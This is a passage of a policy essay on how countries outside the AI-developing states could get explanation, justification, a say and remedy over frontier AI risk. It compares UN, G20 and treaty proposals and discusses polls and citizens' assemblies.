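For a cyberattack, the hazard is the AI agent that might carry it out, the exposure is the number of hospitals it could reach, and the vulnerability is how badly they would cope. If Liberia halves its vulnerability by training an incident response team, it halves this risk, and the team can also handle ordinary online fraud. The overlap ends with a system that could kill everyone, because nothing Liberia does at home makes it much less vulnerable to one. Only the developer states can reduce that risk, by reducing the hazard. A Liberian minister can spend her budget on present problems and still demand that those states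 reduce the hazard, because making the demand costs her almost nothing.

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues treat poverty, repression and extinction as dangers from the same systems. They add that concern about AI in general is not enough, because more powerful systems will bring greater dangers. They want people who care about the Global South to try to influence how companies develop those systems. Someone concerned only about AI in general might regulate a biased loan program in Nairobi and leave the regulation of more dangerous systems to Washington.

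### What international bodies could deliver

An international body could do some of the work that small governments can't. If one trusted team of AI experts could report to all 193 countries, they wouldn't each have to train their own.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already does part of this. Its members serve as individuals, not as delegates of their governments. They can explain to Liberia what scientists know about the danger, but they have no power to enter a laboratory or demand a company's records. The General Assembly asked the panel to inform policy without prescribing it. Bengio went further at the Security Council, where Stanciuc reports that he called for governments to license frontier AI. He may well be right, but people abroad did not elect him to speak for them.

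In Bridgetown, Guterres called on governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't do these things alone. Independent evaluation would matter most to outsiders, because it would let them check a developer state's explanation. But Gill said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", so a company could refuse to be evaluated. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade the American government, which has already rejected global governance of AI.

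Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would seek a Manchester Compact on AI while leading the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China, whose governments control the risk, both belong to the G20, but most outsiders' governments do not. Liberia would be represented only through the African Union, which has one seat for 55 countries. The G20 also works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block any text it dislikes.

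The most ambitious proposal comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, outline a treaty with three aims: sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks, and making legitimate decisions about its future. An additional agreement on safety would sort AI systems into four levels:

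| Level of risk | What the agreement would allow |
|---|---|
| Low | Development with no internationally coordinated rules |
| Higher | Development under a licence and common safety standards |
| Very high | Development only in a joint international laboratory |
| Extreme | No development until there are sufficient safety measures |

A council would make the political decisions, a scientific commission would advise it, an agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and another body would settle disputes. This is similar to the river commission that gave the town below the dam some control. Outsiders could have a real say or very little, depending on who sat on the council.

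Cass-Beggs and colleagues also suggest committing to share the benefits before anyone has earned them. For example, companies could promise to give away profits above a very high level, such as 1 percent of the world's economic output. Such promises are easier to win now because nobody has the money yet. They would help the girl in Azerbaijan, who otherwise has no assurance of getting her share.

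These proposals would give outsiders different things:

| | Explanation | Justification | Say | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Independent science, without access to companies' records | No | No | No |
| Guterres's framework | Transparency and independent evaluation | Common standards to judge reasons by, but no duty to give them | A part in writing the framework | None proposed |
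| Manchester Compact | Disclosure of risks and incidents, with independent checks | None proposed | For G20 members | None proposed |
| Framework convention | Monitoring by an agency | Developers of riskier systems would have to meet common standards | Through the council, if outsiders have seats | A body to settle disputes, but no stated compensation |

The proposals are strongest on explanation, partly because disclosure burdens developer states less than a binding limit would. But none of them clearly requires a developer state to give reasons that Liberians could accept as equals. Under a general duty to share information, a state might publish a long technical report without ever explaining why Liberians should bear the risk.

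The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends combining scattered efforts like these into one framework that governments could negotiate, with separate parts for managing risks, distributing rewards and aligning national rules. Keeping risks and rewards separate might make it harder for a developer state to trade computing power for votes on safety. But any treaty would still be an agreement between governments, so if the general who accepted a risk in exchange for cheap AI has a seat on the council, his people are no better represented.

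### Asking people directly

A poll can reach people whose governments don't speak for them. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reports surveys of adults in 25 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, India and Brazil. More than 28,000 people took part outside the United States. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 16 percent were more excited than concerned, and 42 percent felt both equally. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans.

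Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55 percent trusted their own government, 53 percent the European Union, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. So people in most of these countries trusted their own government more than the United States or China, which control most frontier AI. This somewhat supports the view that governments should speak for outsiders, though Pew did not survey Liberia, where people might answer differently.

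*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Seventy percent thought AI needed regulation, and about three-quarters wanted international laws to be part of it. Kratsios's claim that rules for AI "must be local" therefore seems to have limited support among the people those rules would protect.

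These polls don't show whether outsiders accept the risk of a catastrophe. Pew's question was about daily life, so a Kenyan who was more excited than concerned may have been thinking of school lessons and crop advice, and a worried Italian may have been thinking of her job. Trusting a government to regulate AI well is different from letting it risk your life. Even if a poll showed that 60 percent of Kenyans accepted the risk, those people couldn't accept it for the other 40 percent.

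A more useful question would state the danger, the benefits and the alternative. For example, researchers could ask people whether they would accept a 1-in-1,000 chance that AI kills everyone in return for cures for most cancers, or would rather wait ten years and halve the risk. For half the sample, they could change the chance to 1 in 10,000. If both halves gave the same answers, people would probably be reacting to the idea of extinction rather than its probability, and a government should not treat the result as agreement to any particular level of risk.

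A poll of people abroad would be cheap. A random sample of 1,000 people gives a result accurate to within about 3 percentage points, whether the country has five million people or a billion. A developer state therefore can't say it has no way to find out what outsiders think, though people living under a dictatorship may be afraid to answer honestly.

Most people know little about AI, and citizens' assemblies deal better with this problem. Their members are ordinary people chosen by lottery, who hear from experts and question them before reaching a view. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change used a lottery weighted by population to pick 100 places around the world, and local groups helped to recruit one member from each. The members met online with interpreters. They presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, but governments were free to ignore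 it.

If organisers picked 100 people in the same way to discuss AI risk, about 4 would be American, 17 Chinese and 79 from everywhere else. The chance of including a Liberian would be only about 1 in 15. The assembly could therefore speak for people outside the developer states in general, but it might easily miss a danger specific to Liberia.

The assembly would still be better than writing to Washington and getting no reply. A member who knew that her city was more crowded than American officials had assumed could tell them so in person, with experts present to say whether it mattered. A developer state could agree beforehand to answer each of the assembly's recommendations in writing while keeping all of its power to decide.
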